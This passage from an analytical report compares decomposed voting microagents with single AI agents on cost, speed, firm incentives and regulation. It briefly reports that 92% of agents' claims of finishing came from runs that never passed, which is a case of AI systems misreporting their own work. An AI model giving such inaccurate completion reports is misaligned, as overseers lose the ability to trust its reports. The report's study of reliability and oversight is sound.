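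For comparison, a system that always takes three votes uses two-thirds of its calls for the second and third votes. But ChatDev's reviewers discussed whole programs, so the 59.4% is no guide to the cost of voting on small steps. Salim and colleagues tested only one system and one model, and they counted tokens without measuring whether the review improved the programs.

The price of a check also affects how finely to divide a job. Under Ord's half-life formula, an agent succeeds about once in 16 attempts at a job four times as long as its half-life. If someone divides the job into m equal pieces and checks each before the next begins, each piece takes 2^(4/m) attempts on average. The next table assumes that one attempt at the whole job costs $40, checks catch every error, and dividing the job costs nothing:

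| Pieces | Attempts per piece | Total cost with $10 checks | Total cost with 10-cent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $800 | $642 |
| 2 | 4 | $240 | $161 |
| 4 | 2 | $160 | $81 |
| 8 | 1.41 | $170 | $58 |
| 16 | 1.19 | $238 | $49 |
| 40 | 1.07 | $472 | $47 |
| 100 | 1.03 | $1,069 | $51 |

If each check costs $10, which might pay for five minutes of an engineer's time, the cheapest choice is to split the task into five large pieces, for a total of about $157. If a program does each check for 10 cents, the cheapest choice is about 35 pieces. Even with 10-cent checks, splitting the task further eventually wastes money, and any cost of writing instructions for each piece would lower the best number of pieces. That number would also be lower at either price if the agent's half-life doubled.

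### Measurements that would settle the cost question

The most useful measurement would be the total cost per accepted result, including failed attempts, human checking and design work, at several job lengths. Researchers should let the single agent summarize its record and let the microagents cache their prompts. Otherwise, either design could look better only because the other was badly set up.

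Each design should also run at several budgets. METR (2026) discusses a score that subtracts the cost of a job from its value, and describes two common ways performance rises with spending. In one, each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same number of points, and in the other, each 1% increase raises performance by a fixed percentage. Comparing the two designs' curves would show which uses additional money better, and at what budget that changes.

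Researchers should publish separate counts of fresh, cached and written tokens so that others can recalculate costs when prices change, without repeating the experiment. Researchers should also separately record the minutes people spend checking each result, because wages won't fall with token prices.

The most important unknowns for microagents are how often a cheap model answers real steps correctly and how often it keeps giving the same wrong answer. For single agents, the most important unknown is how much accuracy they lose when they summarize their records. With these measurements, a company could estimate whether Haiku's low price would offset the cost of the extra votes, or whether one loop on a larger model would finish the same job for less.

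## How long a decomposed agent takes

A decomposed agent's running time depends on its critical path, the longest chain of calls that have to wait for one another. Calls outside that chain add to the price of a job but not to its running time. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* treats the critical path as the main thing to shorten.

Votes on one step can run side by side, because no voter needs another's answer. The next step has to wait, because it starts from the winning answer. Meyerson and colleagues therefore calculate that MAKER's running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps, without the logarithmic factor in its cost. At two seconds a call, the twenty-disk Hanoi puzzle would take:

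1,048,575 steps × 2 seconds = 2,097,150 seconds, or about 24 days

Running 300 parallel votes per step instead of three would not shorten a task whose steps must be done in order. Steps that don't depend on one another can run at the same time. For example, a company could sort a million letters in 33 minutes by handling 1,000 at a time, with three votes on each.

Two seconds is probably optimistic for a call that reasons in writing. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) measured about three seconds for a call to a model with roughly 30 billion parameters. At that speed, the puzzle would take 36 days. In the same system, a web search that included reading the pages took about 80 seconds. A second round of voting would add less than 4% to the time of a step with such a search.

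### Did MAKER run its steps in order?

Neither Meyerson and colleagues nor Cognizant reports how long the million-step run took, and the paper does not state clearly whether the steps ran in order. For the preliminary estimates of error rates, the team could compute every position in advance and so request answers for many steps in one batch. The researchers write that this greatly sped up experiments, but they do not make that claim about the full run.

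For the full run, the paper reports how many of the million steps were still undecided after each round of sampling. I think it's more likely that the team sampled all the steps together, round by round, but they could also have run the steps in order and compiled the figures afterward.

The slowest step needed 18 rounds of voting. The first three votes on every step could be sent together, so 16 successive submissions would have been enough. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a batch of up to 100,000 requests usually takes an hour or less. If OpenAI's service was similar and could process all the batches in a submission at once, the whole run would have taken less than a day.

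The zero-error result holds whether the steps ran in sequence or in batches over known positions. Every winning answer was right, so each call would have received the same prompt in both cases. But a running time measured in batches would not apply to real work, where the state at step 500,000 is unknown until step 499,999 is finished.

### Waiting for the slowest vote

A step with three votes takes as long as the slowest of them. If 1% of calls are slow, the chance that a round contains at least one slow call is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Suppose a normal call takes two seconds and a slow one takes 20. The program can wait for all three votes, or it can ask for spares:

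| Method | Average time per step | Time for the Hanoi puzzle | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no vote | 2.18 s | 26.5 days | 1 |
| Three votes, wait for all | 2.53 s | 30.8 days | 3 |
| Four requests, use the first three answers | 2.01 s | 24.4 days | 4 |
| Three votes, replace any that take over 3 s | 2.09 s | 25.4 days | 3.03 |

Requesting a spare vote on every step removes nearly all the delay but raises the cost by a third. Replacing only the late votes saves almost as much time and adds about 1% more calls.

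Ignoring late answers might even improve accuracy, because long answers take longer to write and were wrong more often in the Hanoi run.

*Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) gives the general rule that if one call has probability F(x) of finishing within x seconds, three independent parallel calls have probability F(x)³ of all finishing within that time. The paper compares this to rolling three dice and keeping the highest, which averages 4.96 instead of the 3.5 for one die. More consistent response times therefore help parallel calls more than they help a single call.

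Response times can vary a good deal between calls. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) timed 44 calls that scored research papers. The median was 22 seconds, but about one call in 20 took more than 48 seconds. If each round of voting used three such calls, about 14% of rounds would include at least one that slow.

Wrong answers also add time. With a per-step success rate of 0.9, the puzzle needs a lead of eight votes, and the first eight votes all agree on the right answer in only 43% of steps. The others need at least one more round. Asking for 12 votes at the start would settle about 89% of steps in one round, but it would use more calls than the voting rule's average of ten. A cheap model that makes more mistakes can therefore be slower, unless the company pays for spare votes.

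### Fewer but longer steps in a single loop

A single agent also has to work in sequence. *TomasuLLM* (2026) gives its running time as:

running time = sum over turns of (model's time + slowest tool call in that turn)

Each turn takes longer than a microagent's call, partly because the model reads a longer record and partly because it does more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 long computer tasks. The models averaged 262.5 calls and 94.3 minutes of model time per task, or about 22 seconds per call. Waiting for the model took up between 48% and 76% of each run, and faster model responses would not shorten most of the rest.

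On tasks that required rebuilding a program from examples of its behavior, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 37 steps and 26 minutes, or about 42 seconds per step. A chain of two-second microagents could complete 780 steps in that time, so it would be faster only if each of Astra's steps split into fewer than about 21 dependent microagent steps. An agent can write a whole file in one step, which might easily split into more than 21.

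Step count alone is a poor guide to speed. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task and GPT-5.6 Sol needed 68, but hy4 took 141 seconds per step, and its median solution came after two hours.

One call can also cover many moves of a puzzle. In one method Pushkin and Abbé tested, the model starts from the current position and makes as many moves as it can before the program calls it again. A bare Hanoi move takes roughly ten tokens to write, so 100 moves take about 1,000. Even one of the shortest answers in the MAKER run used 256 tokens for a single move, because each call had to reason from scratch. Making many moves per call saves time only if the model stays accurate without writing out that reasoning. An agent can avoid this problem by writing a program that generates the moves.

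### The price of speed

OpenAI's forum post *Ultrafast mode preview* announced speeds of up to 750 output tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times the standard speed. This implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. At that rate, a 256-token answer takes nearly five seconds to generate. A smaller model might be faster.

The premium for speed has fallen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Anthropic initially charged up to six times the standard price to run Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's *Fast mode* now offers up to 2.5 times the speed on Opus 5.5 for twice the standard price, and OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers the same on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast on the GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027, and six times after that.

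Microagents benefit less from these modes than a model writing long answers does. Anthropic notes that its fast mode mainly speeds up writing rather than shortening the wait for the first token. Suppose a two-second call spends half a second on that wait and the rest writing. Writing 2.5 times as fast cuts the call to 1.1 seconds and the Hanoi puzzle to 13 days. Writing 14 times as fast cuts the call to about 0.6 seconds, and the puzzle still takes a week. Finishing it in a ten-hour night would require each step to take 34 milliseconds.

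The small models that make microagents cheap also lack the fastest modes. Anthropic does not offer fast mode on Haiku, and OpenAI lists Ultrafast prices for its Astra and Sol models but not for Luna.

Customers who can wait get a discount. Anthropic charges half price for batches, which can take up to 24 hours. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests on some models if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40% off for up to eight. An agent whose steps each depend on the previous one could hardly use these discounts, since ten steps would take ten hours if each batch took an hour.

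### Starting the next step early

An agent can shorten its critical path through speculative execution, in which a fast model predicts the outcome of the current step and the program starts the next step from that prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the program discards the early work and continues as usual. *Speculative Actions* (2025) shows that predicting one step ahead can save at most half the running time, because at most two steps overlap.

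Measured savings are smaller so far. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested a system in which a small model ran a sequence of likely actions in advance on a copy of the environment. When the large model's next action matched the first in the sequence, the system accepted the rest. This cut running time by 18.6% on simulated telecom support tasks, with the same overall accuracy.

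Better guesses would save more time. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), the share of correct guesses rose from about 28% to over 50% as the system learned from earlier tasks. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trains the agent to predict its own next tool call, because smaller models from the same family often guessed wrong.

The time saved by guessing ahead in a long chain of microagents depends on how accurate the guesses are. Suppose a program guesses the next 99 positions and runs 100 steps at once. If each guess is right 99% of the time, about 63 steps per round start from the right position. The Hanoi puzzle would then take about nine hours instead of 24 days, but need 58% more calls. If each guess is right half the time, fewer than two steps per round start from the right position, however far ahead the program runs, and the puzzle takes at least 12 days.

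If Meyerson and colleagues did sample all their steps together, they were in effect speculating with perfect guesses. But a program that can predict nearly every result hardly needs the model, so speculation saves the most time on tasks that barely require microagents.

A simpler way to save time when steps are decided by vote is to start the next step when the first vote arrives, and discard that work if the other votes overrule it. At a success rate of 0.999, the program would discard work about once in 1,000 steps, and the chain would move at the speed of the fastest vote instead of the slowest. Nobody seems to have tested this on a long task.

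Some steps, such as sending a payment, have to wait because an agent should not take them on a guess. *AOSpec* (2026) runs early actions in an isolated environment and excludes any whose effects it cannot isolate.

### How long different users can wait

The number of dependent steps a design can use depends on how long someone is willing to wait. The waiting times in this table are illustrative:

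| Use | Acceptable wait | Steps at 2 s each | Steps at 0.6 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversation | 5 seconds | 2 | 8 |
| Interactive coding | 10 minutes | 300 | 1,000 |
| Overnight processing | 10 hours | 18,000 | 60,000 |
| A month-long project | 30 days | 1.3 million | 4.3 million |

A chain of microagents is almost always too slow for live conversation, though a few parallel calls may be acceptable. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compared a single agent with a team that answered questions about medical results. The team made 1.7 times as many calls but took only 1.3 times as long, 19.2 seconds instead of 14.7, because some of its agents worked in parallel. Even the single agent took 13 seconds to begin its answer, which is slow for a conversation.

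Interactive coding is the main market for faster models. The Claude Code edition of Anthropic's *Fast mode* recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid code changes, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. A waiting programmer could accept the delay from a few hundred microagent steps, but probably not from several thousand.

Overnight work can tolerate much longer running times. If each of the 262.5 calls in Li and colleagues' average run became 20 two-second steps, the chain would take just under three hours. That is almost twice the single agent's 94 minutes of model time, but someone who reads the result in the morning would not notice the difference. Running time therefore rules out million-step chains for most purposes, but not chains of a few thousand steps.

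### Comparing times at equal reliability

In existing comparisons, the systems differ in accuracy as well as speed. *MASTA* (2026), a multi-agent system that models and checks security protocols, averaged 21 minutes per task. The single agents in the same test were not consistently faster. OpenAI's Codex took a sixth of the time but scored 0.578 for correctness, compared with 0.698 for MASTA. Claude Code was the slowest system and also scored lower than MASTA.

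*HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) divides web-research questions among agents. The full system answered 184 of 200 questions correctly and took 58 minutes on average. A version that gave each part to one agent instead of a team answered 179 in 28 minutes. The five-question difference could easily be due to chance, so the extra half hour may not have improved accuracy. Dividing the whole question at the start took 68 minutes, longer than dividing it along the way.

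*SquidAgent* (2026) notes that parallel teams are sometimes slower than sequential ones, because agents repeat each other's exploration and then have to reconcile their results. For instance, Vals AI's Opus teams were slower than single agents on web apps.

A fair test would give both designs the same jobs and adjust the number of votes or attempts until both reached the same success rate, perhaps 95%. It would run dependent steps in their real order and stop timing only when the result passed an independent check. An agent's own report that it has finished is not enough, because in Li and colleagues' tests, 92% of such reports came from runs that never passed.

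Researchers should report how long the slowest 5% of jobs take as well as the median, since a company with a deadline has to plan for delays. They should also publish the number of steps on the critical path, with separate times for the model, the tools and any queues, so that others can recalculate the results when models become faster.

A comparison of running times should let the single agent make several attempts at once. If one attempt takes an hour and succeeds half the time, five parallel attempts give a 97% chance that at least one succeeds within the hour, at five times the price. This assumes that the attempts fail independently and that a reliable test can identify a correct result. A chain of microagents that take two seconds each could complete 1,800 dependent steps in that hour, so it would be faster only on jobs that need fewer steps. If the single agent's attempts keep failing,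 a chain that reaches the right answer would be the better choice even if it took longer.

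## Whether firms would adopt decomposed agents without being required to

Even where a chain of small checked steps is cheap and fast enough, firms may still prefer a single trained agent. Before companies sold either kind of agent, one writer predicted that ordinary commerce would favor AI systems with narrow jobs, while another predicted that competition would reward autonomy.

### The forecast of bounded services

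In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. Developers would therefore build components for particular tasks and combine them. He called the end point comprehensive AI services, a collection that would cover every task people want done, including developing new services. He thought military and economic competition would create demand for these services, but saw "surprisingly weak" incentives to build one open-ended agent that improves itself and pursues broad goals.

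Much of his case rests on ordinary engineering benefits. Developers can test a component separately, reuse it elsewhere and have a rival component check its output. A component that does work unrelated to its task costs more to run, so developers would tend to reject it.

Drexler mentions the criticism that many specialized systems could cost more to develop than one general system, and replies that AI will increasingly automate development. That reply is stronger now than in 2019. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies. If a coding agent can build in an hour a workflow that used to take an engineer 100 hours, a firm could afford to build a fixed workflow even if it will run it only a few times. But the same agent might be able to do the job itself, without the workflow.

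Drexler's services are also far larger than microagents. He expected developers to divide work as finely as was convenient, partly because smaller components make faults easier to locate. His forecast therefore supports structured systems in general but is little evidence about voting on every step. He also thought people would probably build general agents anyway, "unless actively prevented", because so many want to.

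### The forecast of autonomy

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, responds to a different safety proposal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to a person. Gwern argued that such tools would lose to agents that act for themselves.

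The first argument is that as models get faster, the human reviewer becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps at 22 seconds each, and someone spends two minutes reviewing its work after every ten steps. The agent works for 6.1 hours and the reviewer for 3.3, so the job takes 9.4 hours, and a faster model can't bring it below 3.3. If the model becomes ten times faster, the job takes 3.9 hours, and review takes up 85% of that time.

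The reviewer may also stop being useful. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing humans made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's second argument is that agents can become more capable than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source. It can also choose to do nothing except answer questions, so with enough training it should perform at least as well as a tool.

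A decomposed agent can act without a person's approval, so it is not a tool in this sense. MAKER made more than a million moves without anyone approving each one. A firm could remove human review and keep the voting, so the first argument counts mainly against human review. The second argument applies more directly to fixed workflows, where the designer has already decided how to divide the work. A trained agent could split a task and vote whenever that helps, but it has to learn when to do so. Moonshot had to add a reward to keep its lead agent from doing everything alone.

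Gwern acknowledged that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". Gwern also made an exception in the forecast for agents that are considerably worse than the alternative.

### What firms had built by late 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked developers how they built their working agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or on trial with users.

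Most of these agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used structured workflows. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but the model decides how to do each part. Some teams used workflows with more than 20 subtasks. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, in an isolated environment with automated checks.

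Teams told interviewers that they had deliberately given up some capability to keep their agents controllable. Regulation does not seem to have been the main reason. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

These results support Drexler's forecast about the structure of products, but not his forecast about their components. He had asked why anyone would expect a compelling advantage from training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. The teams' workflows were specific to the job, but 17 of the 20 teams used general-purpose commercial models, and 14 did no further training of their own.

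The survey is much weaker evidence that firms would adopt microagents with voting. Of the respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human judgment. Price and speed were not the obstacles for many of these teams. Several told the interviewers that running costs were negligible compared with the cost of experts, and 66% of survey respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer. Some teams processed requests overnight.

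These firms had a reliability problem and the money and time to address it, so voting should have suited them. They may have preferred human reviewers because much of their work didn't produce exact answers that a program could count as votes. Pan and colleagues mention customer support, human resources and compliance as areas where simple automated checks miss too much.

Finance appears to have adopted agents early. Among the deployed systems, 44% served finance and banking and 48% served technology, though respondents could choose more than one field. Finance may be overrepresented, because some of the researchers work for the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and respondents came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. The interviewed teams were also concentrated in the Americas.

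### Will the limits last?

Teams said these systems used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now old. Better models give firms a reason to review less often. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a review every ten steps will find an error about 10% of the time. At 99.9%, the firm could review every 100 steps and find errors about as often. If it kept reviewing every ten steps, about 99 reviews in 100 would find nothing.

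Pan and colleagues think that human review could still last as a deliberate design principle. It might last where a firm needs someone to take responsibility for a decision or has no other way to judge the result. But if firms limited their agents only because the models were unreliable, we should expect them to loosen those limits as the models improve. Anthropic's advice to merge specialist subagents into one loop gives some support to this expectation.

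A firm may also keep a fixed workflow simply because replacing it is a nuisance. In one case, Pan and colleagues found that newer models could break an agent whose prompts and tests had been fitted to an older one, so the agent's team kept the older model running as well.

Consumers have moved faster toward general agents. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that on December 2 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) quoted Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

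This is roughly what Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same commercial explanation, that AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want it. The book argues against building such systems, so its explanation is not meant to promote them. However, Zuckerberg's figure for new accounts does not show how many people use Muse regularly or how often they let it act unsupervised. These reports also do not describe either agent's internal structure.

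Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the two markets. A clinic submits thousands of similar insurance requests and can spread the cost of building a workflow over all of them. A consumer who asks an agent to rebook a flight today and dispute a phone bill tomorrow has no repeated series of steps that could be fixed in advance. Firms also do plenty of one-off work, and for that work the pressure to use a general agent should be almost as strong as it is for consumers.

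### Harm that the buyer does not pay for

A firm has good reason to prevent failures that cost it money, but less reason to prevent harm to other people. In the insurance example, a mistake may delay approval of a patient's treatment, and much of the harm falls on the patient, who did not choose the agent.

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to move patient records to a new database. Take the costs of the 1,000-step job worked out earlier, $27 for a single loop that summarizes its record and $58 for three votes on every step. Assume that the single loop leaves a harmful error in 2% of jobs and the voting system in 0.2%. Each error costs the clinic $500 to repair and costs its patients $5,000. The clinic's expected cost per job depends on how much of the patients' loss it has to pay:

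| Share of patients' loss the clinic pays | Single loop | Voting | Cheaper for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $37 | $59 | Single loop |
| 20% | $57 | $61 | Single loop |
| 40% | $77 | $63 | Voting |
| All | $137 | $69 | Voting |

Voting saves $68 per job when everyone's losses are counted, but the clinic chooses it only if it expects to pay for at least 24% of the harm to patients, averaged over all errors. If the law entitles every patient to full compensation but only one in five discovers the error and makes a successful claim, the clinic expects to pay for 20% and keeps the single loop.

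Cheaper tokens, like liability, could make voting worthwhile for the clinic. If all token prices fell by 80%, its own repair costs would be enough to justify voting. But models are also improving, and if both error rates fell by 80% too, the clinic would again need to bear about $1,720 of the loss from each error before it chose voting. Whether firms adopt voting on their own therefore depends partly on whether the price of a vote falls faster than the number of errors it prevents.

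Liability works badly for very rare disasters. Suppose one job in a million causes $10 billion of damage, an average of $10,000 per job. A firm with $100 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so it has reason to spend at most $100 per job to prevent the disaster. A law could require such firms to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to ask how the agent works. Insurers would still need data on failures that have hardly ever happened.

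Decomposition's reliability and its safety to outsiders are different benefits. A buyer gains from reliability whichever design provides it, but the ability to inspect every small step may benefit regulators, patients or the public more than the buyer. Only 12% of Pan and colleagues' respondents gave risk mitigation as a reason for building their agent. If trained agents become as reliable as voting microagents, any remaining extra price for decomposition will be an alignment tax, because firms will lose their private reason to pay for the votes while any public reason remains.

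Reputation could give firms some incentive to adopt decomposed agents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices put pressure on the others. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new employees who chose it because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This pressure might spread decomposed agents if customers began to ask for them. But it works less well for a property that outsiders cannot see, and most people who deal with a firm's agent don't know how it is built.

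Amodei does not consider this pressure sufficient. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he warned against trusting self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company that defects could put the public at risk.

### What the law requires now

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers "may" achieve this through technical redundancy, including backups or fail-safe plans, but they don't have to. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when something abnormal happens. A single trained agent with a good way to stop safely could therefore comply without using voting.

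These duties cover only uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. They usually wouldn't apply to an agent that reconciles a company's ledger. The duties are also not yet in force. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amendment adopted this year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for most listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products.

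Technical standards may eventually matter more than the article itself. A system that follows the official European standard is presumed to comply, so a standard that recommended independent checks could make them the normal choice. The European Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

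Article 15 could affect agents sooner through another clause, which requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. Any such team with a high-risk product would have to start measuring accuracy, and its customers could then use the results to compare designs.

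The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. But often a different company decides how an agent built on the model divides its work. A bank, for example, can put the same model into a fixed workflow or let it run freely, and these rules require neither.

No US federal law appears to prescribe how developers structure an agent. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not prescribe an architecture either. Stanton reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but one expert Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

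### Proposals for new rules

Amodei's November proposals, which Stanton lists as five principles, would not change this. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and the government could block those with unacceptable risks. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The fifth principle would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

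All five concern frontier models and the companies that make them, but they could affect the choice of design indirectly. If they delayed stronger models, single agents would remain error-prone for longer, and firms would have more reason to pay for votes. A system of small models might also be exempt from the rules, depending on how the law defined a frontier model.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) comes closer to regulating architecture. He argues that AI is most dangerous when one system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would limit the computing power used to train and run AI, and hold developers strictly liable for systems that combine all three properties, so that they pay for harm even if nobody proves negligence. Systems that lack one of the properties would face lighter rules, which would give developers a reason to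 keep their products narrow or closely supervised.

A massively decomposed agent would be hard to classify under such a scheme. Each call has almost no autonomy, but a million calls could carry out a month-long project without anyone's approval. The model behind the calls may also be quite general, as gpt-4.1-mini was in the Hanoi run. A regulator who looked only at individual calls would miss what the whole system can do. It would be safer to classify the system by the most consequential action it can take before a person or an independent check can stop it.

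### What the aircraft precedent supports

Supporters of mandatory redundancy can point to flight computers. US and European rules for large passenger aircraft require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours or less. The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, be able to cause a catastrophe.

Aviation rules set a required level of safety and ban single points of failure, but they don't specify how many computers an aircraft needs. Boeing gave the 777 three primary flight computers, each with three processors of different makes. Airbus gave the A320 two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and separately developed software. Both companies used redundancy because they could hardly have met the requirements without it. This is a precedent for setting similar requirements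 for AI agents, which would be less specific than requiring them to use voting.

The ban on single failures matters because nobody can test for a failure rate of one per billion hours, so regulators have to examine the design instead. With no failures observed, showing such a rate at 95% confidence takes about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

AI agents have a milder version of this problem. To show that an agent fails in fewer than one job in 1,000, a tester must run about 3,000 jobs without a failure, which costs $90,000 at $30 a job. Showing a rate below one in a million would cost $90 million, and the tester would have to start again after any substantial change to the model. Regulators can therefore reasonably require a measured failure rate for common errors, but they need a rule about design for catastrophic ones.

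An equivalent of the single-failure rule might bar any single model output from releasing a large payment or deleting the only copy of a record. Something else, such as a person, an ordinary program or a separately built model, would have to approve the action. A voting system could comply if its voters did not all share the same fault, and so could a single trained agent if an ordinary program checked its payments. Well-written rules may therefore make agents safer without leading many firms to adopt microagents.

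Aviation also has a cautionary example of a firm meeting a rule in form only. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system that could push the nose down relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing's safety assessment had not classified a failure of this system as catastrophic, so the strictest requirements did not apply. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The rule against single failures was sound, but it worked only if the manufacturer correctly judged how bad a failure would be.

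### Objections to rules on architecture

The most common objection to requiring decomposed agents is that the rules would soon be out of date. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that politics moves much more slowly than AI. The first European standard for high-risk AI took more than three years, whereas the context resets that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed were useless for Claude Opus 4.5, released about two months later. A law passed in 2025 that required three votes on every step might soon have forced firms to pay for checks that prevented almost no errors.

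Lawmakers would also struggle to define terms such as "step" and "vote". If the law required three votes on each step, a firm could satisfy the wording by calling a whole job one step and running it three times, or by asking the same model three times with the randomness turned off and receiving three identical answers. Human review could become a formality just as easily. Gwern describes signs that US drone operators were becoming rubber stamps as the number of missions grew.

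A rule about results avoids most of these problems, because it does not need to define a step or a vote. A regulator could set a maximum rate of harmful errors for a type of work and let each firm choose how to meet it. The regulator would have to define harm, which is often but not always easier. A wrong payment shows up in the accounts, but if a delayed insurance approval harms a patient months later, nobody may connect the harm with the agent. Firms that report their own failures also have a reason to overlook some, so independent testing and mandatory incident reports would still be necessary.

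Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that this year's changes were "more cosmetic than real" and merely bought time. If so, detailed requirements on architecture would make the problem worse. A failure-rate rule might be less burdensome, since a firm with a reliable single agent would not have to rebuild it.

The remaining objection is that firms will move work abroad. Aircraft makers can't escape safety rules by relocating, because regulators control which aircraft may fly in their airspace. The AI Act similarly covers systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the provider is based. This approach works well for products that need access to a market, but less well for back-office jobs, because a company can run them in another country and bring the results home in an ordinary spreadsheet.

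The same worry arises about China. Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with controls on chip exports and remote access to data centers, and with better protection for models and trade secrets. These measures are meant to preserve a lead in developing frontier models, and would not help a bank that loses customers to a foreign competitor with cheaper agents. The size of that disadvantage depends on the job. In the clinic example, voting adds $31. That is trivial if the job used to cost $900 of an employee's time, but serious if every competitor now charges $40.

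### Evidence that would justify a mandate

A mandate for decomposed agents would need evidence that they cause less harm to outsiders than single agents doing the same jobs, and nobody has that evidence yet. Earlier sections called for a comparison of designs at equal budgets. It could provide some of the evidence if the researchers recorded who each failure would harm as well as how often failures occurred. The comparison should include a single agent with an independent check on irreversible actions. If that agent did as well as the microagents, there would be no reason to require anything more than the check.

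Whether firms would choose the more harmful design still needs to be established. Repeating Pan and colleagues' survey every year would show whether agents take more steps before review as models improve. Firms should review less when there are fewer errors to find, so a rise alone would not be alarming. A rise would be a bad sign if reported harm to customers' customers, patients or the public stayed level or increased while the firms' own losses fell.

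Europe will soon provide a natural experiment. From December 2027, its high-risk rules will cover AI that assesses the creditworthiness of people, but generally not AI that assesses companies. A bank may use the same model for both. If banks add independent checks to personal lending but not to business lending, the legal duty is probably the reason. If they add similar checks to both, either the checks pay for themselves or running separate systems is too much trouble. Interviews could help show which.

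AI companies could test private demand more directly by selling a checked mode at several prices. In this mode, the system would vote on small steps or have a separate model verify them. If most firms bought it when it added 10% to the bill but almost none did when it doubled the bill, a subsidy or cheaper small models might achieve as much as a law. If firms refused it even at 10%, despite good evidence that it protected other people, there would be a strong case for making them pay for the harm their agents cause.

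Governments should try liability and compulsory insurance before requiring a particular design, because those measures let firms find cheaper ways to prevent the same harm. They would fail if firms kept choosing the riskier agent after courts and insurers had priced its errors realistically, or if the possible damage was too large for any firm or insurer to cover. For damage on that scale, a ban on single points of failure would be easier to defend than a required number of votes.
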